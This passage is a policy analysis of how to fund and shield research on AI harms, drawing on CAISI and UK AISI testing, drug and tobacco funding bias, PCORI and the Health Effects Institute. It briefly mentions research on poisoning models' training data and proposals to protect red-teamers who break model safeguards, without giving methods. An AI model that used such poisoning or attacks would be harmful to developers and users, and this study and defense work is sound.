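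The administration dropped the request after 17 days. By then Claude Opus 5.5 and two of the GPT-6 models had been on sale for almost three weeks, so British testers had lost their chance to examine them before release. They could still study models they already had, and the report on GPT-6 Astra came out during those 17 days.

The security argument has some merit, since a model that is good at finding flaws could help a spy who stole it from a tester, and the United States might reasonably want to repair its own systems first. Even so, an American administration interrupted a foreign government's research without a law, a budget cut or a formal order. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the administration had already been deciding which companies could use new models from the same two developers. UK AISI is therefore a good substitute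 for CAISI when the White House is merely uninterested in publishing, but not when it wants to keep a model from outside testers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it set standards for private testing firms and develop ways to trace what AI agents do, neither of which depends on developers' goodwill. This would make the institute more secure, but it would not produce the early warnings that legislators now get only from the institute.

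### The companies as funders and gatekeepers

AI companies are in the best position to study the harms of their products. They have the unreleased models, the usage records, the computing power and many of the most capable researchers. They also publish some of what they find. Anthropic worked with UK AISI on a study suggesting that attackers can corrupt a model's training data more easily than experts had believed, which was bad news for every developer, including Anthropic.

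Companies support outside research too. In 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on controlling future AI systems. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British laboratory that will apply AI to detecting biological threats. The British government is contributing £100 million. The conflict of interest is modest because the laboratory will monitor diseases, but it would be serious if an institute that tests AI models relied on their makers to the same extent.

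The Boston trial came close to that position. One of its three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies helped design and run the trial. Participants used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, which presumably required the developers' consent. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, but the forum and another funder each had a seat on the ten-member advisory board that authorized publication.

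The board's purpose was to check that the paper would not help anyone build a weapon, which is a sensible precaution. The registered plan, blind judging and public analysis code also make it unlikely that anyone distorted the main result. But the result was good news for the industry. A skeptic could ask whether the board would have approved a paper reporting that AI had tripled the novices' success, and nobody knows, because the study didn't find that.

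### What company money did to drug and tobacco research

Drug trials provide the best evidence of how funding can bias results, because there are thousands of them and many test the same products. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies that had compared drug and medical device research by who paid for it. Manufacturer-sponsored research was 27% more likely to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Sloppy methods, as measured by the usual checks, did not explain the difference. A company can run a trial with sound methods and still favor its drug by comparing it with a weak alternative.

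Companies can also leave results unpublished. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, obtained the records of 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and the companies published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. Doctors who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency considered only 51% positive.

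The tobacco industry influenced research mainly by choosing which questions to fund. In 1954, as evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer mounted, American tobacco manufacturers set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised to find the truth. It spent roughly $300 million over four decades, much of it on respectable work in genetics, immunology and cell biology that had little to do with whether smoking kills people. The industry could point to this research as a sign that the question remained open.

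The scientists were not necessarily dishonest. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe About the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed the council's grant holders and found that most thought smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. Their research was on other subjects. Closer ties to the industry were associated with different conclusions. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews and found that 94% of those by authors with industry ties judged passive smoking harmless, compared with 13% of the rest.

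The evidence on selective publication of drug trials applies fairly well to AI. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials only because companies had to register them with a regulator. AI developers have no equivalent duty to list every safety test they run, so the same bias could be just as large and nobody could measure it. The drug evidence is a weaker guide to whether published AI results are accurate. Once a model is on sale, a rival or a university can repeat many tests within days, which makes a false claim about its abilities risky. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. A drug company always wants its drug to look safe, while an AI company may gain from a frightening result if it makes the product seem powerful or leads to rules that its rivals can't afford to follow.

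The comparison with tobacco is weaker in one important way, because cigarette makers denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies say publicly that theirs might be. But a company can steer research away from a danger without denying it. Developers have good commercial reasons to pay for work that makes models obey instructions, since customers want that too. They have much less reason to pay for a study of whether heavy users become lonelier or whether a product puts people out of work. If company money replaced public money, research on questions like these would probably suffer first, even if every funded study were sound.

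### Why AI companies want a federal tester

The NRA wanted the CDC to stop studying guns, whereas OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is the most encouraging difference between the two cases, because the richest organizations in the field are not lobbying to end federal testing.

Companies may have self-interested reasons to support CAISI. Customers may trust a model more after the government has examined it, and developers would rather deal with one federal center than with fifty state regulators. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a company that supports it can still withhold its next model from testing.

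British experience suggests the companies can tolerate some bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic pledged their credits to the biosecurity laboratory less than a month after UK AISI published its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra. They have faced less of it in the United States, where the center has published no evaluation devoted to an American model since its joint test of o1 with UK AISI in December 2024.

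## Which rules protect research money and findings from political control?

OpenAI can stop supporting CAISI, and a foundation can change its priorities, so research that must continue after its supporters leave needs legal protection. Legislatures have tried several kinds of protection in other fields, including medicine and air pollution, but no single one covers topics, budgets, grants, data and publication.

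### A founding statute and a budget line

The Commerce Department set up CAISI without a law from Congress, so the department could also close it. CAISI's funding isn't guaranteed either. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, NIST could spend nothing on CAISI and still follow the instruction.

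Members of both parties want to establish the center in law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced one bill in February 2026, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office. In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved another, H.R. 9363, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew the right amount. His broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also includes $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance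 framework*.

The House bill would make CAISI harder to close but would do little to protect its findings. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated less than two weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the pause in CAISI's publications, the director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". A similar pause would therefore remain lawful. A director who wanted to publish could argue that this wording gives the choice to the director, not the White House. But the commerce secretary appoints the director, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal. An earlier draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), at least required the center to publish its standards and guidelines, but the committee removed that duty six days later.

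The bill also forbids the center from releasing information a company provided unless the company consents. A test result is arguably the center's own work, but a cautious government lawyer might treat it as the company's information.

Even a clear statute may not protect the people who run an institution. Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee NSF and gave its members six-year terms. The administration has dismissed the entire board, and Senate appropriators expressed alarm at the dismissals in November 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

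### Rider wording that allows research

If Congress insists on a rider against advocacy, it can add a sentence such as "nothing in this section limits research, data collection or the publication of results". It can also define advocacy, for example as urging the public or a legislature to adopt a particular law. CDC officials had neither protection in 1996. In 2018, Congress acknowledged in a statement accompanying the law that CDC could study gun violence, but it did not change the rider's text.

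The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, another 1996 rider named after Jay Dickey, shows how much precise wording can help. It bars the health department from funding research in which human embryos are destroyed. Government lawyers concluded in 1999 that NIH could still fund work on stem cells if somebody else had paid to obtain them from embryos. In August 2010 a federal judge disagreed and blocked the funding. An appeals court suspended the order after about two weeks and overturned it the following year. The amendment has stayed in force throughout, but NIH has funded embryonic stem cell research for most of that time. Because the rider named a specific act, lawyers could work out what it still allowed, which nobody could do with the phrase "promote gun control" in the other rider.

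The court fight also shows why the wording has to be in the statute itself. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that limits on the administration now work only if they are clear, enforceable and in the text of the law. It says report language was often enough under past administrations, but that this one "frequently ignored" it. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a harsh critic of the administration. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the latest report from the Republican-majority Senate Appropriations Committee similarly notes that the administration did not comply with earlier limits on cuts within NSF.

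Clear wording does not by itself provide funding, as CDC researchers learned after 2018. The 2027 spending bills were still under negotiation in early December, and stopgap funding was due to expire on December 11.

### A levy paid into a long-term fund

A dedicated tax can free researchers from depending on yearly spending bills. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) compares medical treatments to find which work best for which patients. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029* explains that Congress authorized PCORI in the 2010 health care law as a private nonprofit corporation. The head of GAO, Congress's auditor, appoints most of PCORI's board.

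PCORI's money comes from a trust fund. PIPC's *Friends of PCORI Reauthorization Coalition Commends Congress for Extending Funding* lists the fund's original sources as general tax revenue, transfers from Medicare and a fee on private health plans. In 2019, Congress ended the Medicare transfers and increased the tax revenue to replace them. The fund gives 80% of its money to PCORI and the rest to the health department, according to the National Health Council's *NHC Focus on* PCORI's renewal. Since Congress provides this money years ahead, a rider that restricts only "funds made available in this Act" does not apply to it.

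In return, Congress barred PCORI from making recommendations on insurance coverage, payment or policy. PCORI also may not use a price per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines how long and how well patients live, as a threshold for deciding which treatments are worth their cost. Critics of the 2010 law feared that the government would use such a threshold to deny care to disabled and elderly people.

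These limits are much more precise than the Dickey Amendment, but PCORI has been more cautious than they require. The law forbids a threshold, yet PCORI has told applicants that it will not fund formal cost-effectiveness studies at all. Steady funding evidently does not stop an institution from avoiding a subject that nearly destroyed it.

The trust fund also needs renewal, and money set aside for future years can attract proposals to cut it. In 2019 the funding was weeks from running out when Congress extended it for ten years. In June 2026, METAvivor (2026), a charity for people with metastatic breast cancer, wrote to the House and Senate subcommittees that handle health spending to oppose a proposal to cancel the fund's money for 2027. The same subcommittees decide on gun research. PCORI's supporters still had to defend its budget in the yearly process that the trust fund was meant to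 avoid.

### Joint funding behind an independent board

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has produced the best example of research that opposing sides accepted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor vehicle makers founded it in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution, and each normally pays about half of its core budget. A committee of outside scientists, not the sponsors, selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, which had no part in the selection, reviews the results and publishes a commentary with each report. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit a sponsor.

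The Six Cities study, published as *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993), followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted one. When the EPA relied on this and a larger study to propose limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers refused to publish it because they had promised the participants confidentiality.

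Both sides turned to the Health Effects Institute. It chose a team that had played no part in the original work, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and Harvard gave the team the records. The team first checked the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the calculations. They then tried other statistical models and tested possible explanations that the first researchers had not considered. In 2000 they reported a ratio of 1.28, almost the same as the original. They also found that the risk was greater for people with less education.

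No independent team reanalyzed the data from the 1993 study of guns in the home. Kellermann's critics wanted his data, but there was no institution that both sides trusted with the files. An independent team could have checked the proxies' answers and tested Kleck's objections while the records were fresh.

Congress also chose a blunter remedy for air pollution, a provision that Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added to a 1998 spending bill. It let the public use freedom of information law to request data from federally funded research. The White House budget office then limited it to data behind published findings that an agency had used in making rules.

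The Health Effects Institute's weak point is its finances. Half its core income comes from the EPA, and it could lose that half at once because the money depends on yearly appropriations and on an award that the agency can decline to renew. The institute could continue on the carmakers' money, but it would then be an industry-funded body like the tobacco companies' research council, however honest its committees were. AI developers already pay for some shared research through the Frontier Model Forum, but no government pays half, as the EPA does for the institute. In the Boston laboratory trial, two funders had seats on the board that authorized publication, whereas the Health Effects Institute's sponsors have no such seats.

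### A rule against ministers choosing projects

Britain has written into law the principle that politicians should not choose individual research projects. It is called the Haldane principle, after Lord Haldane, who led a 1918 review of government. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 defines it as the idea that decisions on individual proposals are "best taken following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact", such as peer review. Ministers must "have regard to" the principle when they fund UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, or give it directions.

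A duty to have regard to the principle is weaker than a ban on ministers choosing projects, though people often describe it as one. A minister has to consider the principle and could depart from it with a good enough reason. The Act also leaves overall budgets to ministers. In 2021 the government cut its spending on overseas aid, which left UKRI £120 million short of what it had already promised to aid-related research. UKRI had to reduce or end grants that had passed peer review, although no minister had picked out any individual project.

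Ministers can also put pressure on individual advisers. In October 2023, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, publicly criticized members of a UKRI advisory group over social media posts about the war in Gaza. UKRI suspended the group, but an investigation cleared the members, and Donelan's department paid £15,000 to settle a libel claim from one of them.

The principle would not protect UK AISI's testing, because the institute is part of a government department and its tests are not research proposals to UKRI. In the United States, a similar rule would conflict with the 2025 order that put political appointees in charge of grants, so Congress would have to pass the rule as a law.

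### Deadlines for publication

A duty to publish means that people who dislike a result can't decide whether to release it. For example, the law that created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) requires it to make research findings public within 90 days of receiving them. The duty covers everything PCORI funds, so it needs no special permission to publish an unwelcome result.

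Sponsors of clinical trials often miss such a deadline when nobody enforces it. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results in a public registry, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and 64% at all. The Food and Drug Administration could fine them more than $10,000 a day, but it had not yet fined anyone. The registry did let DeVito and colleagues count the missing results, which nobody can do for CAISI.

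In July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would require anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report on its capabilities and risk assessments by the time it is deployed. Larger developers would also have to publish a yearly independent audit. Penalties would run up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce them, so an uninterested White House could not suspend these publication requirements by itself. But the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on the same subjects.

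Its broad exceptions would let developers remove material from their model reports to protect trade secrets, methods of preventing risk, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could probably use the cybersecurity exception to remove most of what a legislator would want to know about a model like Claude Mythos.

A narrower exception would let the publisher withhold passages but not whole reports. The publisher could remove the steps of a working attack, for example, but would have to leave in the test, the score and whether the safeguards held. Each removal would expire after a few months unless someone other than the developer or the tester's political superiors renewed it. The public would always learn that a report existed and how much of it had been removed.

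### Access to data that companies hold

Europe has the strongest law on access to company data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show that the project concerns a "systemic risk", such as harm to minors or to elections. The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is paying, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the company. The company has 15 days to object that it does not have the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. A company that objects must suggest an alternative.

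Under this procedure, a company cannot refuse access simply because it expects an embarrassing study. The weak point is instead the regulator, which can be slow or timid. The detailed rules for access to nonpublic data took effect only in October 2025, three years after the Act became law.

A separate part of Article 40 requires platforms to let researchers use data that is already public, and regulators have begun to enforce it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Later that month, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country, accusing him of pressuring American companies to censor speech. Because the Act also regulates content, its opponents attack data access along with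 the content rules, even though studying a platform's data does not remove anyone's posts. A law for AI would be easier to defend if it dealt only with researchers' access.

Article 40 has limited use for AI so far. It can cover AI inside a large platform, such as the system that selects posts for a feed, but it does not give anyone access to a developer's unreleased model or incident files. The FRONTIER Act would let licensed auditors see the unredacted records of the largest developers "at any time", but each developer would hire its own auditor. Rep. Trahan's office says GAO would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry. Neither the licenses nor the GAO reports would help a university researcher study a question that no auditor had examined.

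### Protection for people who test AI systems

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a released model by using it, but to test its safeguards they have to try to break them, which most developers' terms of service forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers avoid this work because they could lose their accounts or be sued. They ask developers to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts, for instance by letting universities decide who qualifies, so that the developer can't quietly exclude its critics.

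More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Computer security has a precedent: in 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who test for security flaws in good faith. But that policy does not bind companies, and it does not clearly cover a study of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety testing from a law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

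*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a center to pass each report to every developer it might affect, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others. Congress has taken up a small part of this proposal. One of the bills that the House Science Committee approved alongside the CAISI bill would have NIST set up a voluntary program to track AI flaws and, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, promote "voluntary best practices for addressing AI flaws". A flaw database is useful, but it would not stop a company from banning the person who found the flaw.

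Researchers also need computing power. On the same day, the committee voted 29 to 0 to write the National AI Research Resource into law. The program, a pilot since 2024, gives academics and students access to computers, data and tools. Roll Call quotes Obernolte's concern that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

### The safeguards compared

The table rates each safeguard against five threats, assuming that Congress or Parliament leaves the safeguard itself in force.

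| Safeguard | Rider | Matching cut | Terminated grants | Blocked data | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute and named budget line | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Rider wording that allows research | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| Levy paid into a long-term fund | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Joint funding and independent board | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
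| Haldane principle | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Duty to publish | No | No | No | No | Yes, if enforced |
| Data access law | No | No | No | Yes, if enforced | Partly |
| Protection for good-faith testing | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The measure in the last row counts as partial protection against withheld findings because an outsider who can legally test a released model may be able to reproduce a result the government has kept secret. The levy protects grants partly because PCORI is outside the government, so an order to federal agencies about their grants presumably does not apply to PCORI.

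### A fund for research on AI harms

Congress could combine the stronger safeguards in one fund and pay for it with a levy on the companies that the FRONTIER Act classes as "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A levy of 0.1% of that spending would cost each company at least $3.3 million a year. If together they spent $50 billion a year, the levy would raise $50 million, twice what Congress now sets aside for gun research at CDC and NIH.

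About $4 million of this would pay for two laboratory trials a year like the one in Boston. Another $10 million could go to counting harms, for example by paying medical examiners and fraud investigators in several states to record when an AI system was involved. Training new researchers might take $6 million. The remaining $30 million would pay for 30 new grants a year, each worth $1 million over three years.

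The fund would set aside the full cost of each grant when it made the award. Once it had run for three years, it would hold $60 million in committed money just after each yearly round: $30 million for the new grants, $20 million for those with two years left and $10 million for those in their last year. If Congress repealed the levy the next day, every existing project could still finish, a protection CDC's gun researchers did not have.

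A private nonprofit with a nine-member board would run the fund. GAO's head would appoint three members every two years for six-year terms, and they could be removed only after a finding of misconduct. No one could serve if they had worked for a company that pays the levy, or held its shares, in the previous three years. However, the president appoints GAO's head for a single 15-year term, from candidates that a congressional commission recommends. A president who chose an ally could gradually change the whole board, though replacing a majority would take four years.

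Congress would define the fund's subject by statute as how AI systems harm and benefit the public. Including benefits would avoid the imbalance that Kates and his co-authors complained about in gun research. Outside scientists would rate proposals, and a separate committee would review results, as at the Health Effects Institute. The fund could end a grant only for misconduct, failure to do the work, or danger to participants. It would have to give its reasons in writing, and the researcher could appeal to an outside arbitrator.

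Under the publication rule, the fund would list each project, with its question and main measure, on the day of the award, and would release the results within 90 days of receiving them. A security panel could hold back specific passages for 120 days, roughly the head start defenders had between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. The panel could renew the delay once, after which only a court could extend it.

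An ordinary spending-bill rider would not affect this fund. To cut it, Congress would have to change a tax law or cancel money already in the account. Somebody may still propose that, as PCORI's supporters found in 2026. The fund's main weakness would be access to data. It could pay for trials, surveys and tests of released models, but it could not make a developer hand over usage logs. That would take a law like Article 40, which should probably be a separate bill so that a fight over company secrets would not block the funding too.

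### The objection that protected money answers to no one

A gun owner in 1995 could reasonably have objected to protections like these. Federal researchers seemed to share their agency's goal of fewer handguns, and Congress was the only body through which ordinary voters could stop them. If a trust fund and an independent board had protected the injury center, its critics would have had no remedy. The AI fund would also spend compulsory payments under an unelected board. Its researchers would mostly come from a field in which many people already believe that AI is dangerous, and they might keep choosing one another's projects for decades.

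Supporters can reply that the design leaves the large decisions with elected politicians. Congress would choose the subject, set the levy and decide whether to renew it. It would give up only the power to reject particular projects and hide particular results. Voters would lose little, and they would gain information about whether their representatives are handling AI well. The fund's findings would not bind anyone, so Congress could read them and still legitimately vote against regulation.

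That reply is convincing on publication, because voters don't need politicians to keep finished studies secret unless releasing them poses a real security risk. It is less convincing on the choice of projects, because peer reviewers can share a blind spot, and the gun literature of the 1980s probably had one. Congress could require GAO to audit the fund's choices every three years and publish the proposals the fund had rejected. If the audit found that the fund kept rejecting sound proposals to study AI's benefits, Congress could correct the fund's rules without canceling anyone's grant.

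Renewal terms are harder to settle. An expiry date lets voters end a fund that has gone wrong, but it also gives the companies that pay the levy a chance to end one that has embarrassed them. With yearly renewal, every unwelcome finding would come less than a year before a vote. A permanent fund would justify the gun owner's complaint. PCORI's ten-year term is a sensible compromise because it outlasts any one president and most congressional majorities, though Congress could still let the fund lapse in the tenth year.

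## How can research stay credible to people who distrust its funders?

A good study of AI's harms, paid for by a ten-year fund, could still change few votes. Furnas and colleagues found that Republicans in and around government were much less likely than Democrats to trust scientists to be unbiased. A legislator who thinks the researchers chose their answer in advance can reasonably discount their findings.

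A simple calculation shows how much a reader who distrusts researchers should discount their findings. Suppose a study reports harm 80% of the time when the harm is real and 10% of the time when it is not. A reader who starts at 50% and trusts the researchers should be 89% sure of the harm once the study reports it. A second reader also starts at 50% but thinks there is a 60% chance that the researchers would report harm whatever they found. For this reader, the probability of a report of harm is 92% if the harm is real (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) and 64% if it is not (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), so the same report should raise the estimate only to 59%. The second reader's reasoning is sound, and a larger or more secure budget for the researchers would not change the result.

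### The UN panel and its donors

CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reports that the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI include a senior research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and at most three industry-linked specialists in each working group. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine saw a potential conflict of interest in Russia's nominee to the panel, who it said manages a leading state-owned bank.

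The ties to Google and Microsoft were at least public. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's AI panel had been warned in July, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it named its funders but gave no amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues added that "this is not evidence of capture". Part of the problem goes back to the panel's founding.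 The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution, which did not specify how the panel would set its rules. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels had left such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, to a meeting of all member states.

The critics had ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the end of the article, so readers can decide how much they matter.

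The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), from the UN's climate panel, distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A person has a conflict if they "could secure a direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. A sincere opinion is a bias, which the organizers should balance by choosing other members who disagree. The policy covers only current interests. By this standard, a panel member who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict, while one whose laboratory once had a grant from an investor in that company probably does not. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish every member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and to set up a committee that can make members step aside.

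### Donors who also invest

The Foundation for Freedom Online believes the whole AI safety field works as a "reinforcing system". In its account, companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming incidents, and charities pay journalists to cover them, which increases demand for evaluators.

Some of the overlap in funding is real. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has given money to an AI developer, a campaign group and, through a fund, an evaluator. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI, and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR, which has worked with Anthropic on assessing the risks of Anthropic's models, lists that fund's recommendations among its sources of support.

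This is an association, and it does not show which way a bias would run. Tallinn might gain from a mild report on Anthropic as an investor, or from a frightening one as a campaigner. To show a bias, someone would have to compare results, as Lundh and colleagues did with company-sponsored and other drug research. For AI, several evaluators with different donors could test the same model with the same tools, and an outsider could check whether their results differed according to who funded them. The study would be inexpensive, and both METR's critics and its supporters should want it.

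### What evaluators accept from developers

Evaluators disagree about whether to charge the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a large amount of free use of their models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should charge a fair market price, as firms do in established industries. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help with biological weapons, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others.

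| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Other protections |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, apart from free use of models | Discloses any remaining conflicts in its assessments |
| Apollo Research | Market price | Pay never depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company sit out its evaluation |
| SecureBio | Costs in some cases, nothing in others | Publishes its own reports, and developers cannot remove unfavorable results |

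Apollo's rules prevent a company from paying for a particular answer, but a disappointed customer can still hire someone else next time. Auditors work on the same terms, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company. The danger is greater for small evaluators, many of which could easily come to depend on the developers they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

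METR is more independent, but it still relies on developers for free access, and a developer could damage its work by withdrawing it. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it also has to compete with the laboratories for staff, because judging a developer's safety arguments takes people who know how it trains its models. Rules about donations can't remove the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer soon.

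Under SecureBio's most useful rule, developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not use this to hide a poor result. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the removal affects its conclusions.

### Registered plans and open data

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes its question, main measure and planned analysis before seeing the results. This makes it harder to try twenty measures and report only the one that worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviews 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome publicly, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After that, 2 of 25 did. Standard treatment had also improved, which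 left new treatments less room to do better, so registration probably explains only part of the drop.

An evaluator could register its tasks and pass mark before a developer gives it access to a model. It would still need to be free to follow up on surprises, since some of the most important findings about a new model are things nobody thought to test for. The Boston laboratory trial handled this well by registering its main outcome and labeling the pooled analysis as unplanned.

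Sharing data openly is harder in AI evaluation than in medicine because developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or not, which makes later scores unreliable. SecureBio therefore keeps one set of tasks private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks it has shared. That protects the test, but distrustful readers have to take SecureBio's word for the result. A second team could check the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, much as Krewski's team did with Harvard's air pollution records.

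Sharing data and methods may not win over people who distrust a study's funder. *Open science and public trust in science* (Rosman et al., 2022) reports a survey of 504 Germans and an experiment with another 588. People tended to trust research more when the scientists shared their data and methods, although the experiment's results were less consistent. Sharing did not make up for the trust lost when a private company had paid for the research.

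### What readers do with a disclosure

Canada's government asks AI evaluators to flag potential conflicts of interest (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). Readers deserve this information, but they may not use it well. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the methods and the stated funder. When the stated funder was a company, doctors thought the trial was less rigorous and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They marked down well-designed trials about as much as poorly designed ones.

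If legislators react like those doctors, disclosing a donor lowers their trust in a sound AI evaluation as much as in a careless one. Evaluators that disclose their donors therefore also need to give readers a way to check that the work is sound, such as a registered plan or a repeat of the test by a team with different backers.

### Research and campaigning

Some of the donors who pay for AI safety research also support political candidates. Experiments on other subjects suggest that the kind of advocacy people connect with research affects how much they trust it. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans posts by an invented climate scientist. He lost credibility when he called for more nuclear power plants, but not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants.

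Endorsing a candidate did much more damage. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told a random selection of about 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, so the endorsement hurt the credibility of researchers who had endorsed nobody. It hardly changed anyone's view of the candidates.

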